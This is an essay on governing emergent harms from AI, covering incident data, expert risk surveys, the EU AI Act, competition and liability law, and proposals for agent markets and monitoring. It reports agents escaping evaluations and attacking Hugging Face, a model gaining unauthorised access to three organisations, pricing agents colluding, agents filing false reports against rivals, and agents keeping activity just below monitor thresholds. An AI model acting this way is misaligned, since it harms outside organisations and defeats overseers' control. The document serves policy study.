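| Failure of human oversight | People fail to notice or overrule a system's errors | A program flagged 97% of English tests for possible cheating, and reviewers declared over half of those invalid |
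| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where people use it | Starbucks' scheduling software |

Starbucks' software assigned shifts according to predicted customer numbers. It did what the company wanted, but workers' hours varied dramatically from week to week and often changed at short notice. Hoffmann thinks the company probably did not mean to cause hardship but failed to consider its staff's need for a predictable income.

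Integration harm overlaps with emergent harm but is not the same. Starbucks chose an objective that left out its workers, and anyone who examined that objective could have predicted the result. ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, is a better example of emergence. Chicago's police introduced it in 2016, and an evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to make an arrest. Testing the microphones would not have revealed this, because the delay came from adding their alerts to the workload of a limited number of officers.

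Some emergent harms are classified under categories other than integration harm. Hoffmann lists NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, under failures of human oversight. Its maker says the score should only inform doctors' decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and some let police see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore prescribe less, even to patients in severe pain. The score, the legal duty and the doctors' caution each have a reasonable purpose, but together they deprive patients of treatment. A researcher who measured emergent harm by counting integration harms would miss this case.

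AI failures played a part in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the full database is probably between 38% and 51%, but this range does not account for harms missing from the database. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. When a case could have been either harm by design or integration harm, she assumed that nobody had intended the harm, which may have inflated the number of integration harms.

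### Whether more capable models do more harm

CSET concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Hoffmann did not calculate a correlation, but based this on the many incidents that involved simple systems built for one purpose, such as scheduling shifts. These incidents are good evidence that a rule covering only the most powerful models would miss serious harms.

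Incident databases do not record how often people use each kind of system, so nobody can calculate the risk per use from them. Hoffmann's data therefore do not show that capability matters little. In a hypothetical case where simple systems cause 300 incidents in 3 million uses and powerful ones cause 100 incidents in 100,000 uses, simple systems would account for three-quarters of the incidents, although each use of a powerful system would be ten times as risky. Hoffmann's data also predate the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which no scheduling program could have carried out.

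### Sudden, attributable and newsworthy events

Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many events that attract attention or fit a current debate, because it depends on journalists. Misuse of generative AI has dominated recent debate, so less spectacular integration harms are probably underrepresented. If misuse and integration harm each occurred 1,000 times, and the press reported 20% of the misuse cases and 2% of the integration harms, the database would contain 200 misuse cases and 20 integration harms. Misuse would then look ten times as common. Correcting for this would require knowing the two reporting rates, which nobody does.

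Gradual harms may not appear in incident databases. Hoffmann's examples include the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education. These harms have no specific date and no obvious first victim, so she leaves them out of the study.

Trends are also hard to interpret. The number of incidents in the database grew by more than half between 2023 and Hoffmann's 2025 study. If people's use of AI tripled over the same period, incidents per use fell by about half. If journalists became more interested in AI, the true number of harms may not have changed.

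The small number of emergent harms in such a database is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. It is not evidence that they are common either, since anyone could cite reporting bias to explain why a harm they believe in is missing from the record. Mandatory reporting, which a later section covers, could make the record less dependent on the press, but someone would still have to notice the harm and connect it with AI.

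### A catalogue of what people worry about

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers and institutions have written about, whether or not they have happened. In March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026, *The AI Risk Repository*). The documents overlap, so the same risk can appear many times, and repeated entries are not necessarily further evidence that it is real.

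Slattery and colleagues coded each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. Of the 1,480 risks described in enough detail to code, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people. They coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and 62% as occurring after a system goes into use.

This scheme is a poor fit for emergent harms because it puts risks that come from interaction between people and AI in the same "other" category as risks whose cause the document left unclear. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from such interactions, and say the documents seldom explain how.

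They also sort the risks by subject into 24 types. One type, multi-agent risks, includes collusion and cascading failures among AI systems and falls under AI system safety and limitations. Competition between developers and governance failures fall under socioeconomic and environmental harm, so someone looking for emergent harms would need to search both groups.

Only about five of the documents in the repository (7%) mention multi-agent risks. This shows a gap in most lists of AI risks, but Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not record how likely or severe risks are, or how they interact.

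### A survey of 272 experts

A related team used the same 24 types to ask experts which risks matter most. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could change them in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

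For each risk they felt qualified to judge, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so experts may have imagined different policies.

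Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, tied for the highest average severity at 3.49. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this race at 16.6% without new precautions and about 7% with them. Their estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities also fell by about ten percentage points, but from a higher 21.5%. Experts may therefore think the race is easier to slow than dangerous capabilities are to control, although Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their study design why some estimates fell more than others.

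The chance of a catastrophe from governance failure, in which rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI, was about 14% without new precautions. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe, so their average severity was no higher than 3.44. With precautions, the chance of a catastrophe was between 5% and 10% for both governance failure and multi-agent risks. One expert called multi-agent systems more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own. If that is right, rating them separately will miss part of their effect.

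### Who should deal with the risks

Experts also rated each group's responsibility from 1 to 5. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received equally high ratings for most risks. Users and the wider public usually received 2 or 3, although experts judged them the most vulnerable.

Experts' comments show how they applied this to particular risks:

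- On competitive dynamics, one expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company that set minimum safety standards and policed its members. Governments could encourage this with small nudges.
- On governance failure, one expert held governance bodies responsible by definition, while another thought AI firms shared the responsibility to the extent that they lobby against regulation.
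- On multi-agent risks, one expert considered infrastructure providers highly responsible because agents' requests pass through their services, where they could require agents to identify themselves. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement over these companies' responsibility as largely a question of values, which more data would not settle.

The survey partly supports the case against relying on rules for developers. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to improve safety bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, adds that model safeguards alone may not solve problems such as competition between companies or market concentration, and suggests competition policy and labour protections as well.

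But this is mainly an argument against leaving safety to developers' goodwill. As in the earlier example of carmakers, a rule that binds every developer could solve this within one country. Saeri and colleagues want primary responsibility to stay with developers and governance bodies, partly because a safeguard built into one model can reduce many risks at once. Most of their experts would probably disagree that emergent harms are a reason to regulate developers less.

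The ratings are also weak evidence of whether a developer could prevent a given harm. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of who should act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who contributes to the harm, but asked experts for only one score. An expert might give a developer a 5 because it is rich and skilled, even if the harm depends on how customers later connect its model to other systems.

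### Belief and measured frequency

The probabilities from this survey summarise what experts believe. Testing whether those beliefs are well calibrated would mean checking that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and there have been too few AI catastrophes to do that. Waiting until 2030 will not help much, because even if the 16.6% estimate for competitive dynamics is exactly right, there is an 83% chance that no such catastrophe will occur by then.

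Saeri and colleagues give several reasons why the estimates may be too high. Specialists often consider extreme outcomes more likely than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Each expert also rated only risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most.

The definition of catastrophe is also broad. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society as a whole became richer. The figures are therefore not comparable with those from earlier tournaments, in which forecasters gave chances of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030 for disasters on the scale of 800 million deaths.

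Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new precautions were taken, but these estimates cannot be combined by simple arithmetic. With each of the 18 risks at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>) if the risks were independent, and 10% if they all depended on the same underlying event. Experts did not estimate how the risks were connected, although such connections make a harm emergent.

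Experts, like the press, may pay more attention to sudden events. Saeri and colleagues suspect that participants could picture a catastrophe more easily for security risks than for gradual social change. If so, a slow emergent harm could be missing from the incident records and be rated too low in the survey. To measure how often such a harm occurs, researchers would need a study like the one described earlier for job applicants, which would also cover people whose experiences never make the news.

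## What existing law reaches

Few laws mention emergent harm. Whether a law covers it depends on who has a duty, what triggers that duty, and whether it still applies when several lawful systems cause harm together. The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. The Act therefore seems at first to govern one system or one firm at a time, as the argument about missed harms assumes.

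### High-risk systems

Apart from bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications and scoring credit as examples. Providers must reduce risks before sale and monitor their systems afterwards, while deployers must follow the provider's instructions and supervise the system. None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026).

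Once in force, the duties will cover some interactions between AI systems. *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, where relevant, how those systems interact with other AI systems. If the three hiring filters in the earlier example came from three suppliers, each supplier would have to consider how its filter interacts with the other two. But only the employer, as the deployer, could see the result of the whole process, and the Act does not explicitly require deployers to test it.

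Under EU discrimination law, an employer is liable for indirect discrimination if a seemingly neutral practice puts women at a particular disadvantage without good justification, even if no one intended it. A court can apply that test to the share of women who get through all three filters.

The Act also addresses part of the evasion that Paz imagines, in which firms split one high-risk system into several smaller ones. Its exemption for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task could encourage such splitting. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as most software that scores applicants would.

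The Act would apply very unevenly to the cases in earlier sections, had they all happened in the EU under the current text:

| Case | Do the high-risk duties apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three hiring filters | Yes, from December 2027 | Hiring is a high-risk use |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Probably to the risk-scoring model, from December 2027 at the earliest | The Act governs the model but not the rule on full repayment |
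| Petrol-pricing programs | No | Setting fuel prices is not a high-risk use |
| Robotaxis blocking fire engines | Hardly at all | Vehicle safety has its own legislation |

### What the EU means by systemic risk

Separate rules, already in force, apply to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which has a narrower meaning in EU law than a risk to a whole market or society. The definition in Article 3(65) has three parts:

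1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market. This may be because the models reach so many people, or because they harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such harm must be actual or reasonably foreseeable.
3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the firms that build on the model to their customers.

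Kolt and colleagues object that the definition largely ignores cascades and unpredictable risks. If a provider has to consider only foreseeable effects, it can leave out the surprising ones.

However, they quote only the list of harms in the second part. The third part covers risks that spread, and harm to society as a whole need not have an identifiable victim. The European Commission's edition of *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, lists "the effects of interaction and tool use" among the matters that need attention and mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but create no duties of their own.

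The definition also requires the effects to be foreseeable, but the provider need not foresee exactly how they will come about. A provider can foresee, without knowing the trigger, that a hundred agents with the same fault may fail together. Kolt and colleagues are still right about kinds of harm that nobody foresaw, which meet the definition only after they have happened.

The first part of the definition seems to be a more serious limit. The trial-and-error pricing programs described earlier kept prices high without high-impact capabilities, and the agents that jammed one road ran on a small model. If less advanced models can cause the same harm, it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced ones.

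### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet their duties. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to providers of AI systems. But signatories agree that they should consider other software that may foreseeably incorporate their model. According to CSET, they must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks.

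A provider that took this seriously would test groups of agents as well as single ones, but the code does not bind the customers who combine agents. The European Parliament also points out that signing the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

Providers must also report serious incidents. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act defines serious incidents as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Because it includes indirect effects, this definition can cover harms with several causes. But providers would not have to report a gradual rise in rents, because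 it is not an incident.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened reporting channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. Reports from those firms could reveal harmful interactions that no single model provider can see.

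### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first major test of these powers concerns agents that escaped from evaluations. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, as described earlier, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

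On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may be able to rely on two research exemptions in the Act's original text, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests.

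Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, somewhat supports this reading because it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use.

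Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. This matters because OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in its incident. Another law firm's guide, Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, instead considers internal use outside the Act if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect anyone's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the condition that the model must not pose systemic risk, which the most capable models would not meet.

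The exception for real-world testing looks like a weaker argument against the companies, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data and check compliance, and neither company meant to run one. The Commission, and perhaps eventually a court, will have to decide whether agents under evaluation were in internal use or only being tested.

Neither side's case depends on whether the agents acted as a group. OpenAI both developed and operated its agents, so the dispute is about when its duties began rather than who had them.

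### Platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating interactions. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, and before any major change, the companies that run them must assess the systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including harm to elections, public debate, health and children. This duty applies even if no user breaks the law. The companies must also reduce the risks and undergo independent audits, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

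A platform runs its whole network, so it can measure effects that spread between users, which the experiments during the 2020 US election could not measure. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data for studying these risks, including the results of a platform's own tests of new features, but they cannot order a platform to run a new test. Access can also be hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

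Each company assesses only its own service, so a rumour that grows by moving back and forth between two platforms might look minor in both assessments.

### Financial markets

Financial law places some duties on those who run the markets where firms interact. EU rules require exchanges to be able to halt or limit trading when a price moves sharply within a short time. Because the price movement is the trigger, exchanges can act without first finding a faulty program or a guilty trader. This suits events like the Flash Crash, in which many firms withdrew from the market at once.

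Supervisors can also look for dependence on shared suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they oversee technology companies whose failure could disrupt much of the financial sector. Their first list, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer.

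This oversight mainly covers the security and availability of a supplier's service. It is less suited to the danger that Nagaraj and Lee describe, in which many agents running on one model make the same damaging decision while the service works normally. Supervisors also lack information. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI-related weaknesses.

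### Pricing without an agreement

Competition law exists to prevent harm to markets, but its main ban on collusion may be hard to apply to pricing programs because it requires some form of agreement. The US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

A firm may lawfully watch a rival's prices and match them on its own initiative. Otherwise, a petrol station could break the law just by matching the prices of the one across the road. Two programs that separately learn to keep prices high may therefore fall outside the ban on price-fixing agreements, because nobody has agreed to anything.

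A shared supplier can make an agreement easier to prove, particularly if competitors knowingly give it private data so that it can set prices for all of them. Using the same software is not enough by itself to prove an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that the licences themselves did not restrain trade.

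The US Justice Department's case against the rent-software supplier RealPage concentrated on private data. The department sued in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it accepted a court-appointed monitor and limits on its use of data. Two states also passed laws on pricing software:

| Measure | Who must comply | Main restriction |
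|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | RealPage | It may not use competing landlords' private data when recommending a rent, and may train its software only on private data at least a year old |
| New York law, in force since December 2025 | Landlords and software suppliers | They may not knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that combines several landlords' data, or supply it for that purpose |
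| California law, in force since January 2026 | Users and suppliers of shared pricing software in any industry | They may not use software that draws on competitors' data as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coerce others into adopting its prices |

California also made it easier to start a lawsuit. Plaintiffs must still plausibly allege an agreement, but no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the firms.

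If shared software raises rents as much as Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, restricting its data may lower them. But these measures would do little about two petrol stations whose separate programs react to publicly posted prices. New York's law covers only housing, and California's applies only when at least two parties use the same pricing method.

Some authorities can act even if nobody has broken competition law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if it finds that features of the market harm competition. Its predecessor used this power to make the airport operator BAA sell several airports, including Gatwick and Stansted. Germany gave its Federal Cartel Office a similar power in 2023.

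A power of this kind fits emergent harm well because the trigger is the condition of the market, not one firm's misconduct. An authority would still have to show that the pricing programs were weakening competition and find a remedy that worked. This could take years. The BAA investigation began in 2007, and the last sale came in 2013.

### Why liability needs a cause

Someone who has already suffered harm may be able to sue for negligence. The claimant normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused damage as a result. Courts usually test causation by asking whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

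This question can have an awkward answer when many parties contribute. Suppose six robotaxis from six companies block an ambulance, and removing any one of them would not let it through. Each company can truthfully say that the ambulance would have been blocked even without its car.

Statistical evidence may not be enough either. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants would be rejected by every employer if the employers did not share hiring software, and that 150 are rejected by every employer when they do. The shared software accounts for 50 of those 150 applicants, but nobody can tell which 50. Each of the 150 can show only a one-in-three chance that the software made the difference. Civil courts generally require proof that a cause is more likely than not, so all 150 could lose their cases.

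Courts have sometimes relaxed these requirements. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had developed tumours after their mothers took DES during pregnancy sued the drug's manufacturers. They could not identify which company had made the pills, so California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those companies had all sold essentially the same drug, which the women said was defective. When an emergent harm comes from different systems that each met a reasonable standard, a court may find no negligence to apportion.

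Product liability requires a defective product but not carelessness. A new EU directive explicitly includes software and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. To decide whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This could help someone injured by two connected devices, even if each was safe alone. If the technical evidence is too complex for the claimant to fully prove a defect or causal link, a court can presume it as long as it is at least likely.

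The claimant must still identify a product and someone responsible for it. The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly injury, damage to property and destruction of data, so it would not compensate a tenant for higher rent or an applicant for a lost job. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove causation in negligence claims about AI, so those claims remain under each country's ordinary rules.

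## Proposals for governing emergent harms

Existing law mostly places duties on particular firms, but a harmful interaction may involve agents that no single firm controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts groups of agents into three tiers according to how much governance they share:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Who could fix a harmful interaction |
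|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | A software firm's team of coding agents | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations that accept common rules | Suppliers' agents on a shared marketplace | The organisations together, or whoever runs the marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | Agents that deal with strangers' agents on the public internet | Sometimes no existing body |

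An ordinary rule for operators can work in the first tier. The other two require someone to create an authority or persuade many firms to act together.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, to adapt their rules as conditions change, and to intervene on weaker evidence of danger when a system is closely connected to others. For instance, if interim tests of a model revealed dangerous capabilities, a regulator could tighten safety standards without waiting for the final results.

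Proponents of early precautions argue that the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of an early precaution only add up. Suppose a fault in a trading tool affects 10 firms now, the number doubles each week, and each affected firm loses £1 million. In five weeks, the fault will affect 320 firms. A £5 million precaution that stopped the spread at once would prevent £310 million of damage, so it is worth taking if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5/310, or about 1.6%. But if the fault spreads to only 10 more firms each week, the precaution prevents £50 million of damage, and the chance must exceed 10%.

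Their comparison with pandemics is weakest on this point, because AI regulators often have no equivalent of case counts to estimate growth from. Also, not all emergent harms grow like infections. Margins at German petrol stations took about a year to start rising, which left time to gather evidence. The San Francisco traffic jam formed in one evening, probably too fast for any regulator to respond.

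Public health offers examples of precaution succeeding and failing. Singapore and South Korea responded to Covid-19 with cheap early measures such as face masks, which The Loop's *How we can learn from South Korea and Singapore* counts as a success. In 1976, the US government responded promptly to a swine flu outbreak at an army base by vaccinating about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

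Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that precaution can sacrifice more benefits than it protects. *Preparing for the next pandemic* (Birch, 2024) proposes four tests that a citizens' assembly could apply to a precaution: whether it is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. Pausing a faulty trading tool for a week would pass the necessity test more easily than banning it.

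LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues warn in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that policymakers who panic about a new AI ability may regulate it in a way that locks in its more dangerous aspects. They favour an "elastic" response that can grow quickly after a surprise. To guide that response, they support Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen's proposal for a global observatory, which would maintain an incident database and could identify the events and measurements that signal unacceptable risk.

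A weakness of adaptive rules is that governments can loosen them as well as tighten them. Kolt and colleagues list an American executive order of October 2023 among the frameworks that were easy to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act lets officials revise some provisions without passing a new law, but Kolt and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what information should prompt a revision. This vagueness makes it easier for a regulator to do nothing, though they think it may be an advantage, since no list can anticipate every contingency.

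### Testing groups and watching them in use

A regulator could require operators to test a whole group of agents before using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing release criteria for agentic systems on how independently they act, how sensitive their field is and what they can do. *Position* (2026) argues that evaluators should test an agent in its environment rather than a model alone. For emergent harms, that environment has to include the other agents.

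The experiments described earlier support such a rule, but they also suggest that thorough tests would be expensive and that an operator would have to repeat them whenever the group grew or its instructions changed. In the open tier, nobody can test the group in advance because nobody knows which agents will join it.

Group tests can also reveal which safeguards work. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which instructions not to collude could fail when collusion was profitable, but rules enforced by an outside system while the agents were running could reduce collusion. A regulator who accepted a written instruction as proof of safety might therefore approve a group of agents that ignores it.

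Monitoring can catch some harms that testing misses, and financial supervisors and medicines regulators have long relied on it. It works best when some people remain unexposed. During the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States, researchers could compare rates of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and the government suspended the campaign that December. Monitors lose that comparison if everyone adopts the same AI software at once, and incident reports would still miss gradual harms.

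Agents may also learn to avoid the monitors. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest watching for sudden increases in transactions between agents, or for one group taking over a shared resource. They expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, so they want to keep some measures secret and change them over time, as in a financial audit. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work when agents act very quickly and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

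Paz recommends that governments treat a new rule as a hypothesis and test it in a simulation before adopting it. For example, a simulation of a bias audit rule could let employers split one hiring system into several smaller ones and show whether discrimination persisted. Governments used epidemic models in a similar way during the Covid-19 pandemic. However, the modeller must decide in advance how firms can respond, so the simulation will not reveal evasions the modeller left out. Simulations may be most useful for rejecting rules that fail even against simple evasions.

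### Rules for the places where agents meet

Better training may not help if careful agents lose to careless ones. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten bring home a full catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law argue that people should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in training individual agents.

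Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose an elaborate version of this. They think that a network of limited agents might together become as capable as a human across most tasks, without any developer building such a system. To reduce the danger, agents would trade in a controlled market with these features:

- A gateway checks what agents receive from the outside world and what they send to it.
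- Each agent has an identity that others cannot forge, linked to its legal owner.
- Agents pay for burdens they place on others. An agent that fills a shared database with 95% redundant material, for example, pays a high fee because it makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate.
- Agents deposit a bond before risky work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently.
- Circuit breakers slow down or stop trading when warning signs appear.

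The bond must be large enough to deter cheating. If an agent's owner can gain $1,000 by cheating and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the bond must exceed $5,000, because at that amount the expected loss (0.2 × $5,000) only equals the gain. Honest owners also have to tie up that money, which favours large firms.

Fees and circuit breakers seem to fit emergent harm better than bonds do. A bond penalizes misconduct, but the agents that jammed one road in the experiment had broken no rule. Fees and circuit breakers can work even when no agent has broken a rule, because a fee discourages each agent from adding to a shared burden and a circuit breaker responds to the state of the whole market.

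Circuit breakers have had mixed results in finance. Prices recovered from the Flash Crash after a five-second trading pause in Chicago. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the market twice in four trading days, and the regulator suspended it after concluding that traders had rushed to sell as prices neared the limit. Keeping the limit secret, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, might prevent such a rush, but it would also make it harder for traders to plan for a halt.

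*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concedes that a market completely sealed off from the rest of the economy would be useless, while any opening creates some risk that a crisis inside will spread. Firms may also prefer to trade on the open internet if it has no fees or bonds. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that certified agents could charge higher prices, which would work only if customers were willing to pay for safety. They acknowledge that many of their measures are still undeveloped, and that anyone who captured the central controls could turn them off or use them as a weapon.

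### Reputation and enforcement among agents

Online marketplaces such as eBay let strangers trade by publishing each seller's record. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that such records will not work for AI agents. An owner can replace an agent's model, instructions or memory while keeping its name. Agents are easy to copy, so one with a bad record can return under a new name. Agents may also not respond to punishment.

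They cite a condition for reputation to sustain cooperation,

q > c/b,

where q is the chance of knowing a partner's record, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the partner. If helping costs 1 and is worth 4, q must exceed 25%. Suppose agents can look up a partner's record in 40% of encounters, but half of these records describe a model that the owner has since replaced. Agents then have useful information in only 20% of encounters, and cooperation breaks down. Hu and colleagues would rather constrain and monitor agents while they act than rate them afterwards.

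Linking each agent to its owner partly answers this objection, because the owner stays the same when the model changes and has money to lose. But the owner's record is a good guide to the agent's behaviour only if the owner knows what the agent will do.

Agents can also turn an enforcement system against one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), groups of agents competed to market products, win chatbot users or catch fish. Half of each group tended to break the rules because the researchers had either trained them on harmful material unrelated to these tasks or told them to win at all costs. Any agent could report another, and the system immediately removed the reported agent.

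In the marketing and chatbot tasks, the agents with harmful training filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had taught them to. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing task, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced its own catch.

Ye and Steinhardt then kept a score of each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. When the two systems removed the same share of bad agents, their best system removed half as many good ones as the original. However, no design was best in every setting. Another AI model also decided what counted as a violation, and its verdicts agreed with those of a more expensive checker in 81–89% of cases.

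People may not notice when an AI agent gets them a worse deal, so an authority that waits for complaints could miss the harm. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long market at Anthropic in which AI agents traded items on behalf of 69 employees. In some runs, a stronger model represented some people and a weaker one represented others. The stronger agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike for $38. Yet people with the weaker agent rated their deals almost as fair as people with the stronger one did.

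Baronchelli, who co-wrote the naming-game study, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer several institutions with different powers, as financial markets have. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) describes a similar proposal for "polycentric" oversight, shared among several authorities. Such a system would be harder to capture than one central controller, but someone it harmed might have to approach several bodies before finding the one responsible.

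### Treating a group of agents as responsible

The law can sometimes hold a corporation liable when no individual is clearly to blame. In Franklin and Rachman's interview *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List suggests that corporate liability could be a template for some AI systems. List considers a group an agent only if it represents its surroundings, has goals and can act to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public square does not qualify, even if its movement has emergent properties.

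Group liability might apply to the OpenAI agents that coordinated through message boards, since they shared information, divided up work and pursued a common goal. The agents that crowded onto one road had no common goal, and two rival pricing programs don't have one either. Group liability would therefore miss many emergent harms, including some of the hardest to blame on anyone.

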